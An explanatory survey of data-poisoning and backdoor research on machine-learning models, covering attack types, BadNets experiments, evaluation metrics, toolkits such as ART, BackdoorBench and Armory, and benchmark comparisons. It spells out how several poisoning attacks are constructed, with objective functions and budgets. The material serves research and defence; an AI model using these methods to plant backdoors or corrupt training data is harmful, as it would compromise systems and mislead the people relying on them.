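# Open benchmarks, toolkits and datasets for machine-learning poisoning research, and the limits of current evaluation

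## What a poisoning experiment consists of

A poisoning attack changes what a machine-learning model does by tampering with its training data or training process. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, traces the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled Polygraph, a program that generated signatures for computer worms, by feeding it doctored network traffic. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and later ones targeted image classifiers, malware detectors and language models. Developers now collect much of their training data from the open web. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that an outsider can leave corrupted files online and wait for a bot to collect them.

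Poisoning here means tampering at training time. The word is also used for planting texts in the document store that a retrieval-augmented language model searches before it answers. The planted texts can steer the answer without changing the model's weights. Such experiments involve no poisoned training run, so their scores should not be compared with the ones described below.

### What the attacker wants

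Researchers mostly stage these attacks themselves. They poison a dataset, train a model on it (the victim model) and count how often the model does what the attacker wanted. The behavior they count depends on which of three goals the attacker has.

Availability poisoning aims to lower the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, ideally until nobody can use it. In the 2008 attack on spam filters, the attackers put words from legitimate mail into messages that the filter would learn as spam, so the filter then scored legitimate mail as spam too. NIST observes that anyone who monitors the model's accuracy will usually notice this kind of attack.

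Triggerless targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one chosen input, which the attacker never modifies, without changing its other behaviour. For example, Goldblum and colleagues describe Venomave, an attack that changes how a speech recognition system classifies a particular person's utterance of a particular digit.

In a backdoor (or "trojan") attack, the model behaves normally until a trigger, such as a sticker, a phrase or a pattern of pixels, appears in the input. This is the only kind of poisoning that requires the attacker to influence both the training and the test inputs, for example by putting a sticker on a stop sign that the model will see.

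The usual measure for the last two goals is the attack success rate (ASR), which is defined differently for each. For a backdoor, it is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's outcome, so one trained model provides thousands of trials. For triggerless targeted poisoning, it is the share of attack attempts that succeed, and each attempt normally requires a separate training run. An ASR of 90% may therefore be calculated from 9,000 images for a backdoor, but from a few dozen trained models for triggerless targeted poisoning.

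Attackers also differ in whether they control the labels. In dirty-label poisoning, the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned samples. The simplest form, label flipping, changes nothing else. In clean-label poisoning, the labels stay correct, which suits cases where somebody else does the labelling. NIST gives the example of malware classification, where attackers can submit files to a threat-intelligence platform but antivirus software assigns the labels. Clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned samples than dirty-label ones.

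It may seem odd that correctly labelled data can poison anything. Feature collision, an early method for triggerless targeted attacks, shows how. The attacker takes an ordinary training image $x_b$, say of a dog, and a target image $x_t$, say one photograph of a bird, and solves

$$x_p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_b\|_2^2$$

where $f$ stands for the layers of a network that turn an image into features. The first term pulls the poison $x_p$ towards the bird in feature space. The second keeps it close to the dog pixel by pixel, and $\beta$ sets the balance. A person checking the dataset sees a dog with the label "dog". After training, images labelled "dog" crowd the region of feature space around the bird, and the model (if the attack works) calls the bird a dog.

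### What the attacker knows and controls

A threat model specifies what the attacker and defender each know, control and want. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, architecture and training settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about it, except perhaps the model's answers to queries. A grey-box attacker's knowledge falls between the two.

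The attacker's knowledge of the victim's training procedure matters because many attacks simulate it. Goldblum and colleagues write the general problem as one optimisation inside another. The outer problem is to find altered samples that cause the error the attacker wants once the model has trained on them together with the clean data, and the inner problem is the victim's training run. An attacker who knows the training procedure can simulate that run, while one who doesn't has to train a stand-in model and hope that the poisons also work on the victim's model. Feature-collision attacks in particular are brittle when the victim's architecture and training settings are unknown.

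Sources apply these labels differently. In the survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) classify attacks crafted on a stand-in model as black-box, although they acknowledge that the attacker has partial knowledge of the data or the model. NIST discusses the same technique under grey-box attacks when it covers availability poisoning. Readers can therefore learn little from the term "black-box" in an abstract until they check what the attacker had access to. NIST's white-box category also includes adaptive attackers, who know the defence and design their attacks against it.

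Cinà and colleagues distinguish three situations in which an attacker has some control over training. The victim may train a model from scratch on data from untrusted sources, fine-tune a pretrained model on such data, or outsource the training entirely. In the last case the attacker can do far more than edit samples, but the finished model has to pass the customer's accuracy check, which an ordinary availability attack would fail.

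### BadNets, step by step

The standard teaching example is the backdoor attack that Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in *BadNets* (2017). They copied random training images from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and added a bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy. They then gave the copies false labels and added them to the training set. In the version meant to make the model mistake one particular digit for another, its error on clean images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model trained without the altered copies. It failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of marked images. In a second experiment, on American traffic signs, a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note made the model classify 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs, while average accuracy on clean signs fell only from 90.0% to 89.3%.

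CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Gu and colleagues did not use it, but later benchmarks routinely run their attack on it. An experiment might go as follows.

1. The experimenter takes the clean dataset and picks an architecture. PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small image network, reaches 93.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without any poisoning, according to Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024) in *BackdoorBench*.
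2. She draws M = 500 of the N = 50,000 training images, stamps a small patch in the corner of each, and relabels all of them "airplane". The poison rate is M/N, or 1%.
3. She trains the victim model on the mixture in the ordinary way.
4. She measures clean accuracy (CA), the model's accuracy on the 10,000 unmodified test images. For the ASR, she stamps the patch on the 9,000 test images that do not show airplanes and counts how many the model calls airplanes.
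5. She applies a defence and measures both again.

Suppose the victim's model classifies 9,300 of 10,000 clean test images correctly and labels 8,100 of the 9,000 stamped images as airplanes. These invented numbers give a CA of 93% and an ASR of 90%. The victim then fine-tunes the model on 2,500 images known to be clean. The model now classifies 9,100 clean images correctly and labels 180 stamped images as airplanes, so CA has fallen to 91% and ASR to 2%.

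The table gives an example of measured results, for BadNets on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18 at a 10% poison rate, from *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024).

| Defence | CA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.32 | 95.03 |
| Fine-tuning on clean data | 89.96 | 1.48 |
| Fine-pruning (removes suspect neurons, then fine-tunes) | 91.31 | 57.13 |
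| NAD (fine-tunes under the guidance of a second network) | 89.87 | 2.14 |
| Neural Cleanse (reconstructs the trigger, then unlearns it) | 89.05 | 1.27 |

An ASR of about 1% is as low as one should expect. A model with 90% accuracy misclassifies a tenth of its inputs, and if those errors are spread evenly across the nine wrong classes, it labels roughly 1.1% of non-airplanes as airplanes even without a backdoor.

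All four of these defences work after training. A defender can also act before training, by looking for suspicious samples and deleting them, or during it, by changing the training procedure so that poisoned samples have less influence. Wu and colleagues add a stage when the model is in use and the defender screens inputs for triggers. Which defences are possible depends on what the defender has access to. Someone who downloads a finished model cannot clean its training data, and many repair methods need images that the defender knows to be clean.

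The poison rate depends slightly on whether poisoned images replace clean ones or are added to them. Altering 5,000 of 50,000 images in place gives a rate of 10%. Adding 5,000 stamped copies to the 50,000 originals, as Gu and colleagues did with their digit images, gives 5,000 in 55,000, or 9.1%.

### Why one score is not enough

Clean accuracy (CA) alone would not reveal the attack, because a good backdoor barely changes it. Attack success rate (ASR) is also insufficient by itself, because a useless model can have a low ASR. If the attacker's target label is "airplane", a model that labels every picture "truck" has an ASR of zero but a CA of 10%.

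Something close to this happens in real evaluations. In one set of runs in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2023), a model backdoored with BadNets started with a CA of 97.28% and an ASR of 93.44%. One of the nine defences compared reduced the ASR to 0.00%, which ranks it first by that measure, but it also reduced the CA to 3.56%.

Some authors fold the two scores into one. The defence effectiveness rate (DER), which Wu and colleagues use, is

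$$\text{DER} = \frac{\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ASR}}) - \max(0, \Delta_{\text{CA}}) + 1}{2}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the fall in that score from before the defence to after it. The ruined model above gets (0.9344 − 0.9372 + 1)/2, or 49.86%. That sounds like a middling grade, but a defence that does nothing whatever gets exactly 50%. A DER near one half can mean a useless defence or a destructive one, and only the separate scores tell them apart.

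Neither CA nor ASR shows whether a repaired model classifies triggered inputs correctly. The model may stop labeling a stamped frog as an airplane but label it as a deer instead. Wu and colleagues therefore also report robust accuracy, the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to their true class. They found a larger shortfall in robust accuracy on datasets with more classes, where more wrong labels are possible.

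### Scoring a detector

Defences that look for poison rather than repair its effects need different measures. For example, a training set might contain 1,000 images, 10 of them poisoned, and a detector might flag 30 images. These numbers are again made up.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned (10) | 8 true positives | 2 false negatives |
| Clean (990) | 22 false positives | 968 true negatives |

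The true-positive rate is 8/10, or 80%, and the false-positive rate is 22/990, or about 2.2%. Accuracy is a poor measure because this detector classifies 976 of 1,000 images correctly, while one that never flags anything classifies 990 correctly.

At the same rates on the CIFAR-10 example, the detector would catch 400 of the 500 poisoned images, discard 1,100 clean ones, and leave 100 poisoned images among the remaining 48,500 (about 0.2%). Finding out whether a backdoor survives requires training on those remaining images and measuring the ASR.

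Most detectors give each item a score, and the experimenter picks a threshold. A lower threshold flags more poison but also more clean data. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, summarises performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned item above a random clean one, so chance is 50%. If two poisoned images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three clean ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the poisoned image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. The items can also be whole models, some with backdoors and some without. A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold. When poison is rare, even a false-positive rate of a few per cent can produce far more false alarms than true detections, as the table shows.

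### What the experimenter has to fix

Every score above depends on choices that a headline number does not show.

| Choice | In the example | Evidence that it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues found most defences much weaker on Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) than on three sets of smaller scale |
| Architecture | PreAct-ResNet18 | In the same benchmark, attacks whose trigger varies with the image generally did worse on VGG19-BN, a network without skip connections |
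| Training recipe | From scratch, ordinary settings | Gu and colleagues had to change the step size and batch size in some runs before training converged |
| Poison budget (how many samples, and how far each may change) | 500 images, one small patch | Against one clean-label attack, a defence that sets aside 500 suspects caught no poison at a 5% rate and 500 poisoned images at 10% (Wu and colleagues) |
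| Target | Every other class becomes "airplane" | On MNIST, sending each digit to the next one raised the error on stamped images to 0.56% on average (Gu and colleagues) |
| Defence settings | Fine-tuning on 2,500 clean images | Pruning defences swing widely in both CA and ASR with a single parameter (Wu and colleagues) |
| Attacker's knowledge | Can edit data, does not know the defence | Feature-collision attacks weaken when the victim's recipe is unknown (Goldblum and colleagues) |

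The row on budget is counterintuitive because more poison can make an attack easier to stop, by widening the difference between poisoned and clean samples. Chance also affects the results, because experimenters usually pick the images to poison at random. Wu and colleagues report large swings in attack performance when they repeat the draw.

The name of an attack does not determine these choices either. For BadNets, Gu and colleagues assumed the attacker was an outside trainer who could alter anything in the training process, while Wu and colleagues class it as an attack that changes only the data.

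*TARE* (2026), a study of the drawbacks of backdoor defences, illustrates how large the effect can be. It tests BadNets on CIFAR-10 in two set-ups. The first follows the BackdoorBench pipeline, with PreAct-ResNet18 and a 10% poison rate, and the second uses a plain ResNet-18 and a 5% poison rate. The two defences, fine-tuning and NAD, had the same settings in both. Fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.5% in the first set-up and 37% in the second, while NAD left 1.4% and 48%. Fine-tuning cleared the backdoor from all 11 models in the first set-up and from 1 of 8 in the second. Because the set-ups differ in both network and poison rate, the figures cannot show which difference was responsible.

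## The datasets and software toolkits

Most researchers who study poisoning take an ordinary public dataset and poison it themselves, with their own code or a toolkit. Few download data that is already poisoned.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Training / test items | Why researchers use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28×28 pixels, grey | 10 | 60,000 / 10,000 | Trains in minutes |
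| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32×32 | 10 | 50,000 / 10,000 | The usual default, cheap enough for hundreds of training runs |
| CIFAR-100 | Colour photographs, 32×32 | 100 | 50,000 / 10,000 | As cheap as CIFAR-10, with only 500 training images per class |
| GTSRB | German traffic signs, various sizes | 43 | 39,209 / 12,630 | A misread sign has an obvious safety cost |
| Tiny ImageNet | Colour photographs, 64×64 | 200 | 100,000 / 10,000 | More classes and larger images at moderate cost |
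| ImageNet-1K | Full-size photographs | 1,000 | about 1.28 million / 50,000 | Closer to the scale of practical classifiers, but expensive |
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews | 2 | 6,920 / 1,821 | Short texts and a simple task |
| AG News | News items sorted by topic | 4 | 120,000 / 7,600 | Text with more than two possible labels |

For Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet-1K the second figure counts validation images, because the test labels are not public.

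The number of classes in a dataset limits the poison rate of a clean-label backdoor, which normally poisons only images of the target class. One class makes up 10% of the training set in CIFAR-10, 1% in CIFAR-100, 0.5% in Tiny ImageNet and about 0.1% in ImageNet-1K, so a clean-label attack with a 5% poison rate is possible on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100. On GTSRB the limit depends on the target sign, since the classes range from 210 to 2,250 training images (0.5% to 5.7% of the set).

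On a two-class dataset, ordinary errors also raise the attack success rate (ASR) of a model that has no backdoor. In SST-2, every misclassified negative review is labelled "positive", so a model with 92% accuracy would show an ASR of about 8% if its errors fall evenly on both classes. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the figure is about 1%.

SST-2 also comes in two versions. The larger one, in the GLUE collection of language tasks, includes phrases taken from the sentences and has 67,349 training items. A 10% poison rate means 692 poisoned samples in the smaller version and about 6,700 in the larger.

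### Fresh poison or fixed files

When each study generates its own poison, the poisoned images usually differ even between two papers that both report "BadNets on CIFAR-10 at 1%". The choice of images alone can change an attack's strength, so a small gap between defences in different papers may be due to chance. Other researchers also can't inspect the poisoned data afterwards. If a bug left the trigger off half the images, the only symptom would be a weak attack, which might be mistaken for a strong defence.

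Regenerating poisons also takes a lot of compute when an attack optimises each poisoned image. Gradient matching, also called Witches' Brew, is a triggerless targeted attack that alters training images so that learning from them pushes the model towards the attacker's goal. The default settings in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.attacks.poisoning* allow 8 restarts of up to 250 epochs each. A researcher who needs many separate attempts to estimate ASR reliably has a strong incentive to use fewer restarts or epochs, which makes the attack in the comparison weaker than the published one.

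Fixed files of poisoned data have drawbacks. The poison is optimised for the stand-in network used to create it, so a file released in 2020 may work less well on newer architectures even when no defence is used. Defence designers could also tune their methods to the file. ImageNet's terms restrict it to non-commercial research, which complicates distributing altered copies.

For simple triggers, researchers can publish the trigger and the indexes of the poisoned images instead of the images themselves. SecML-Torch's *secmlt.adv.poisoning* package supports this. Its backdoor class takes a clean dataset, a function that adds the trigger, the attacker's label, and either a share of the data to poison or an explicit list of indexes. With the list, a second lab can rebuild the same poisoned set from a few kilobytes of text. For optimised poison, researchers would still need to publish the altered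 pixels.

### The general toolkits

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is a Python library that began at IBM and now belongs to a Linux Foundation project. Cankurt, in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART)*, counts more than 55 attacks in the library, most of which have nothing to do with training data. The poisoning module has 11 attack classes. Five implant backdoors in classifiers, three carry out targeted attacks without triggers, two implant backdoors in image generators, and one attacks support vector machines, an older kind of classifier.

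Cinà and colleagues listed six defences in ART in June 2022. They include activation clustering, which groups each class's training images by the network's internal activity and looks for a suspicious cluster, and STRIP, which overlays other images on an input and checks whether the prediction stays the same. ART separates tools that find poisoned data from tools that modify a trained model. It accepts images, tables, audio and video, but many of its poisoning attacks assume image inputs.

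SecML, from an Italian university lab, is narrower. Cinà and colleagues describe its poisoning attacks as availability attacks on support vector machines, logistic regression and ridge regression, and they list no poisoning defences in it. Researchers can compute the effect of a poisoned sample on these small models quite precisely, so the library is better suited to studying the mathematics of poisoning than to testing modern networks. SecML-Torch is the same lab's newer library for neural networks.

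TrojanZoo covers only backdoors in image classifiers. *TrojanZoo* (2020) presents it as the first platform dedicated to evaluating backdoor attacks and defences together. Wu and colleagues count 8 attacks and 14 defences in it, compared with 20 and 32 in their own BackdoorBench. These counts are imprecise because they depend on what is treated as a separate method. BackdoorBench's 32 defences include STRIP twice, once for cleaning training data and once for screening inputs, while ART's basic backdoor class accepts any trigger function and could cover what another list counts as several attacks.

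TrojanZoo builds each method as a subclass of more general classes, while BackdoorBench keeps a flatter structure, which Wu and colleagues think is easier for academics to follow. They have an interest in saying so, but the claim has some merit, because in a deep hierarchy the setting that determines a result may be three files away from the attack. However, a hierarchy also means that a correction in a parent class applies to every method below it.

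BackdoorBox and Backdoor Toolbox are two easily confused PyTorch codebases for image backdoors. Yiming Li and colleagues published BackdoorBox in 2023. Tinghao Xie and Xiangyu Qi wrote Backdoor Toolbox, which includes attacks that Qi and colleagues designed to evade detectors that look for poison in a network's internal features. If a paper names only "the backdoor toolbox", readers can't tell which implementation the researchers used.

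OpenBackdoor covers text, where a trigger has to be something like a rare word, an added sentence or an unusual grammatical pattern, so almost none of the code written for images can be reused. Wu and colleagues list OpenBackdoor, TrojanZoo and TrojAI (a collection of backdoored models) among the few libraries or benchmarks built for backdoors.

Armory is a test harness, software that runs other people's attacks and defences under fixed conditions. The contractor Two Six Technologies built it for GARD, a programme on deceptive attacks against AI at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA (2021) says that Armory takes most of its attacks from ART, which GARD did not create but was paying to improve. Armory's *Poisoning*, a documentation page from October 2022, covers dirty-label and clean-label backdoors, Witches' Brew, Sleeper Agent (a clean-label backdoor attack), and four attacks on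 object detectors.

The next table gives licences and the latest recorded activity. The dates for Armory and TrojanZoo come from Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Those for Armory are from its *armory-testbed* and *armory-library* pages. Ecosyste.ms last checked the TrojanZoo repository in November 2024.

| Toolkit | Data | Licence | Latest activity on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | Images, tables, audio, video | MIT | Version 1.20.1, July 2025 |
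| SecML | Mainly numerical features and small images | Apache 2.0 | Version 0.15 series |
| TrojanZoo | Images | GPL-3.0 | Code change in August 2024 |
| Armory (original) | Images, video, audio | MIT | Code change in January 2024 |
| armory-library (successor) | Images and other types | MIT | Release in June 2024, code change in July 2025 |

The licences affect how code can be reused, but none of them restricts running experiments. Under MIT or Apache terms, a company can include an attack's code in a proprietary testing product as long as it keeps the notices. Under the GPL, anyone who distributes software containing TrojanZoo code must offer the source on the same terms.

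### One pipeline from data to score

A researcher might use Armory to test a poison filter on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who wants the model to classify images of birds with a patch on them as airplanes. Armory calls bird the source class and airplane the target class.

The user puts her choices in a configuration file, and one command runs the whole experiment inside a container, a packaged software environment that keeps library versions the same across machines. Armory loads the training images into memory as large arrays, which can exhaust the memory of smaller graphics cards. It then selects some of the 5,000 training images of birds and passes them to an ART object, which stamps the trigger on each one and changes its label to "airplane". The configuration file sets the trigger's size, position and opacity.

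The filter runs before the final training. Many filters rely on how a trained network responds to each image, so by default Armory first trains a copy of the model for the filter to use. The filter deletes the images it flags as suspicious, and Armory trains the victim model on the rest.

Armory also offers a "perfect filter" baseline, which uses the experiment's own record of which images are poisoned to delete exactly those images. No real defender has that record, but the baseline helps show whether a filtered model does badly because of the filter. If accuracy is still poor with the perfect filter, the problem is the loss of training data or the model itself, and a better filter would not help.

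Armory reports four main scores:

- accuracy on all clean test images
- accuracy on clean birds
- accuracy on the whole test set after the birds have received the trigger
- ASR, the share of triggered birds that the model calls airplanes

This ASR is measured on 1,000 test images of birds, whereas the all-classes-to-airplane version of the attack uses 9,000 test images. It also doesn't measure whether the patch makes the model classify frogs as airplanes. A reported "ASR" for "BadNets" can therefore refer to either of two rather different measurements.

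For a filter, Armory also reports true and false positives and the number of images deleted from each class. It measures whether the filter treats unusual images worse by using a separate network to split every class into typical images and outliers, then subtracting one group's deletion rate from the other's. A filter that deletes 2% of ordinary birds and 12% of odd-looking ones has a difference of 10 percentage points. A low overall false-positive rate would hide this difference, and the trained model might do badly on the birds that were already rare.

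One more score shows whether the wrongly deleted images come mostly from a few classes. Let $p_c$ be the share of class $c$ among the wrongly deleted images and $q_c$ its share among all clean images. Armory's documentation calls the score perplexity, and its formula amounts to

$$e^{D}, \qquad D = \sum_c p_c \ln\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

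According to the page, the score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for identical distributions, but the formula never gives less than 1 because the divergence is never negative. If the clean data has two equal classes and all false alarms fall in one of them, the formula gives 2. With a minus sign in the exponent, it would give 0.5, which fits the description. Anyone who recomputes the score from the documentation could mistake a biased filter for an excellent one.

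### How a reimplementation departs from the original

The errors that matter most are usually hard to notice. A toolkit's version of an attack can run without raising an error and produce a plausible attack success rate, yet still differ from the attack in the paper.

In Armory, the setting called "fraction to poison" means different things for different attacks, so what a value of 0.1 means on CIFAR-10 depends on the attack.

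| Attack in Armory | What the fraction refers to | Images poisoned at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label backdoor | The source class | 500 |
| Clean-label backdoor | The target class | 500 |
| Witches' Brew, one target class | The whole training set, capped at the size of the target class | 5,000 |

In the last case the attacker has altered every training image of the target class. The documentation describes the configuration format as "complex and disorganized". It warns that some fields seem to have been copied between files without anyone checking whether they are needed, and that Armory ignores the section for choosing metrics. A run without poison needs a special switch because ART sometimes fails when the poisoned fraction is zero.

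A toolkit's default settings can make an attack differ substantially from the published version. Souri and colleagues introduced Sleeper Agent in 2021 with three main components: gradient matching, careful selection of which images to poison, and retraining the stand-in model while crafting the poison. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox supports all three, but by default it selects images at random and does not retrain. The default version is probably weaker, so a defence that stops it may not stop the full attack.

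Other defaults are too favourable to the attacker. ART's gradient-matching class allows each pixel value to change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, while the main CIFAR-10 experiments in the original Witches' Brew paper allowed 16. ART's default for the clean-label backdoor is 0.3, or about 76 steps. A change that large would often be obvious on a colour photograph, but the attack is meant to get past a human labeller.

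ART describes its feature-collision attack as a "close implementation" of the 2018 paper *Poison Frogs!* and documents one difference. The weight $\beta$, which keeps the poison close to the base image, depends on how many features the network produces. *Poison Frogs!* fixed that number at 2,048, the right value for its network, while ART calculates it for whichever network the user supplies. ART's approach is arguably more sensible, but $\beta$ grows with the square of the number of features, so with the same coefficient, it is one-sixteenth as large for 512 features as for 2,048. The poison then drifts further from the base image, so ART recommends a larger coefficient. Two labs could enter the same coefficient in the two versions and get visibly different poison.

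### When the trigger goes on

Image training nearly always includes augmentation, random changes that make the model less dependent on exact positions. The standard recipe for CIFAR-10 adds a 4-pixel border, crops a random 32×32 window from the result, and mirrors it half the time. Whether the trigger is added before or after augmentation matters a great deal.

A 3×3 patch flush with the bottom right corner stays whole along each axis in five of the crop window's nine positions and disappears completely in two. If the patch is added before cropping, the chance that it stays intact is therefore $(5/9)^2$, or 31%, and the chance that the window misses it entirely is $1-(7/9)^2$, or 40%. Mirroring moves the patch to the left in half of the cases where any of it remains.

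If the patch is added before augmentation, about 200 of the 500 poisoned images in any pass through the data have no patch but are still labelled "airplane". They act as mislabelled images and teach the model nothing about the trigger. If the patch is added after augmentation, all 500 have it in the same corner, where it will also be at test time. The second attack should be easier for the model to learn, but the first may produce a backdoor that tolerates a shifted patch. Both are legitimate experiments, but readers can't tell which one was run if a paper reports only "3×3 patch, 1%".

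Software design often determines whether the trigger is added before or after data augmentation, without anyone choosing the order. Armory adds the trigger to the stored arrays before training starts, so any augmentation during training comes later. A wrapper like the one in SecML-Torch adds the trigger to whatever the clean dataset returns. If the user has put the augmentation inside that dataset, which is common in PyTorch, the trigger is added after augmentation.

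Colour scaling causes a similar problem. Training code usually subtracts a mean from each pixel value and divides by a standard deviation, roughly 0.49 and 0.25 for the red channel of CIFAR-10. A value of 1 means full brightness before this step but about 74% brightness after it, so a "white" patch comes out light grey if the code stamps it after scaling. If the training code stamps the patch after scaling and the test code stamps it before, the trigger differs slightly between training and testing, and this mismatch alone may lower the measured ASR.

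The best safeguard is to reproduce a result from the original paper, with its dataset, network and budget, before comparing anything new. This check would reveal most of the differences described here, but it requires extra training runs, and some methods are hard to reproduce. Wu and colleagues left algorithms out of BackdoorBench when their many settings or high randomness made them difficult to reproduce. That is a reasonable rule for a usable toolkit, but it favours methods that are easy to rerun, which may not be the strongest.

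A shared implementation can also hide mistakes. If researchers all use the same faulty code, their results agree but are all wrong about the attack. Agreement between papers is better evidence when the results come from separate implementations.

### What has changed since 2022

In June 2022, Cinà and colleagues made an inventory of poisoning resources that listed only ART, SecML, the advBox library (which had attacks on a toy problem), the TrojAI models and a framework for comparing attacks. They concluded that the field still lacked off-the-shelf implementations. This was a little harsh, since their list left out TrojanZoo, which had been public since 2020.

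Tools for studying backdoors in image classifiers have improved since that inventory, with the release of BackdoorBench and BackdoorBox, and OpenBackdoor added tools for text. ART has grown less. Its documentation now lists 11 poisoning attacks, up from the 8 that Cinà and colleagues cited, and the additions are Sleeper Agent and two attacks on image generators. The toolkits still offer little for availability poisoning beyond the older attacks on small models.

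Armory shows what can happen to a toolkit when a funded programme ends. Its developers now tell everyone outside GARD to use armory-library instead, and Ecosyste.ms found no commits to the original in the year before its last check. Development of armory-library continued, with 73 commits from three people in the year to July 2025, but a project that small can stall when one person changes jobs. Some guides to the field are also out of date, including *awesome-data-poisoning-and-backdoor-attacks*, an Ecosyste.ms-indexed list of papers and tools that its owner has marked "no longer maintained".

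Active maintenance can also break old experiments. According to NewReleases' *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*, that version of ART dropped support for two older machine-learning frameworks, MXNet and the first generation of TensorFlow, and removed attacks that worked only with them. Researchers who want to rerun experiments that depend on these features have to install an earlier version. In June 2026, releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* still listed 1.20.1 as the newest release.

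releasealert.dev shows a critical vulnerability in ART versions up to and including 1.20.1, which covers the newest version on that list. A component written for the Kubeflow platform loads model files without the setting that stops PyTorch from running code hidden in them, so someone could use a malicious model to attack a researcher's computer. The flaw affects only that component, not ART's poisoning attacks, but people who study backdoors load models from strangers more often than most and have good reason to do it on an isolated machine.

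## Benchmarks that compare attacks with one another

Toolkits supply working code for attacks, but researchers have to run two attacks on the same data and network with the same budget to find out which is stronger. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) made this comparison in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* for attacks that make an image classifier assign a chosen image to a chosen wrong class. They reran four published attacks in roughly their original settings, changed one condition at a time, and then ran six attacks on a common test.

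### The six attacks

All six are clean-label attacks. Four are triggerless and two are backdoors.

Feature collision, the method described earlier with dogs and birds, appears in the common test with a hard limit on pixel changes in place of a penalty:

$$x_p^{(j)} = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - x_b^{(j)}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Here $j$ indexes the poisons, and the other symbols mean the same as before. The $\infty$-norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$.

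Convex polytope needs only some weighted average of the poisons' features to match the target's features, so no single poison has to match them. This works because the last layer of a network is a linear classifier, and a linear classifier that labels every poison "dog" must also label every weighted average of their features "dog". Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bullseye Polytope* that once the target is just inside the region that the poisons span, the optimisation does not push it further in, so a slightly different victim network may put it outside again. Their attack, also called Bullseye Polytope, gives all poisons equal weight, which keeps the target near the centre and avoids the slow search for weights. Crafting ten poisons took them seven minutes, compared with 603 minutes for convex polytope.

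Witches' Brew works on gradients instead of features. During training, each image pushes the network's weights in some direction. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, compute the direction $g_t$ that would teach the network to give the target image the attacker's label. They then alter the poisons so that their combined push, $\sum_j g_j$, points the same way, by minimising

$$1 - \frac{\langle g_t, \sum_j g_j \rangle}{\|g_t\| \, \|\sum_j g_j\|}$$

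Training on the correctly labeled poisons then also trains the victim's model to make the attacker's intended error. The method doesn't need the feature layers to stay fixed, so it is suited to attacking victims who train a network from scratch, while the three attacks above are mainly suited to victims who reuse a trained one.

The clean-label backdoor distorts each image to make the object hard for a network to recognise, then adds a small patch, which becomes the easiest thing to learn. The hidden-trigger backdoor is feature collision with a patched image as the target. The training images have features that resemble those of patched images, but the patch itself appears only at test time.

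### One change at a time

The baselines follow the original papers, and they show how little those papers had in common.

| Attack | What the victim does | Poisons | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | Fine-tunes an AlexNet variant on all of CIFAR-10 | 50 | 92 |
| Convex polytope | Retrains the last layer of a ResNet-18 on 500 images | 5 | 88 |
| Clean-label backdoor | Trains a narrow ResNet from scratch on all of CIFAR-10 | 500 | 86 |
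| Hidden-trigger backdoor | Retrains the last layer of an AlexNet variant on all of CIFAR-10 | 800 | 69 |

Each score is the share of 100 trials in which the attack succeeded, with the target, base images and copy of the network drawn at random for each trial. The scores can't be used to rank the attacks, if only because the hidden-trigger attacker had 160 times as many poisons as the convex-polytope attacker, but they provide a baseline for testing the effect of changing one condition.

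| Change from the baseline | Feature collision | Convex polytope | Clean-label backdoor | Hidden-trigger backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Augmentation, pixel scaling and SGD | 51 | 12 or 19 | 1 | 11 |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4 | 88 (already used) | 80 | 18 |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Features learned on CIFAR-100 | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |
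| Architecture the attacker has not seen | 4 | 16 | 86 (already so) | 2 |
| Target image mirrored | 7 | 40 | – | – |

The feature-collision and convex-polytope papers used Adam rather than stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual algorithm for training image networks. For convex polytope under SGD, Schwarzschild and colleagues report a success rate of 19.09% in their main text and 12% in the appendix. The 12% figure seems to follow their protocol, because a percentage of 100 trials must be a whole number.

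The paper concludes that SGD makes networks much harder to poison, but its appendix supports this only for the convex polytope attack. With augmentation and pixel scaling, that attack's success rate fell to 37% under Adam and 12% under SGD. The feature collision attack succeeded 42% of the time under Adam and 51% under SGD, so the optimiser can't explain its fall from 92%.

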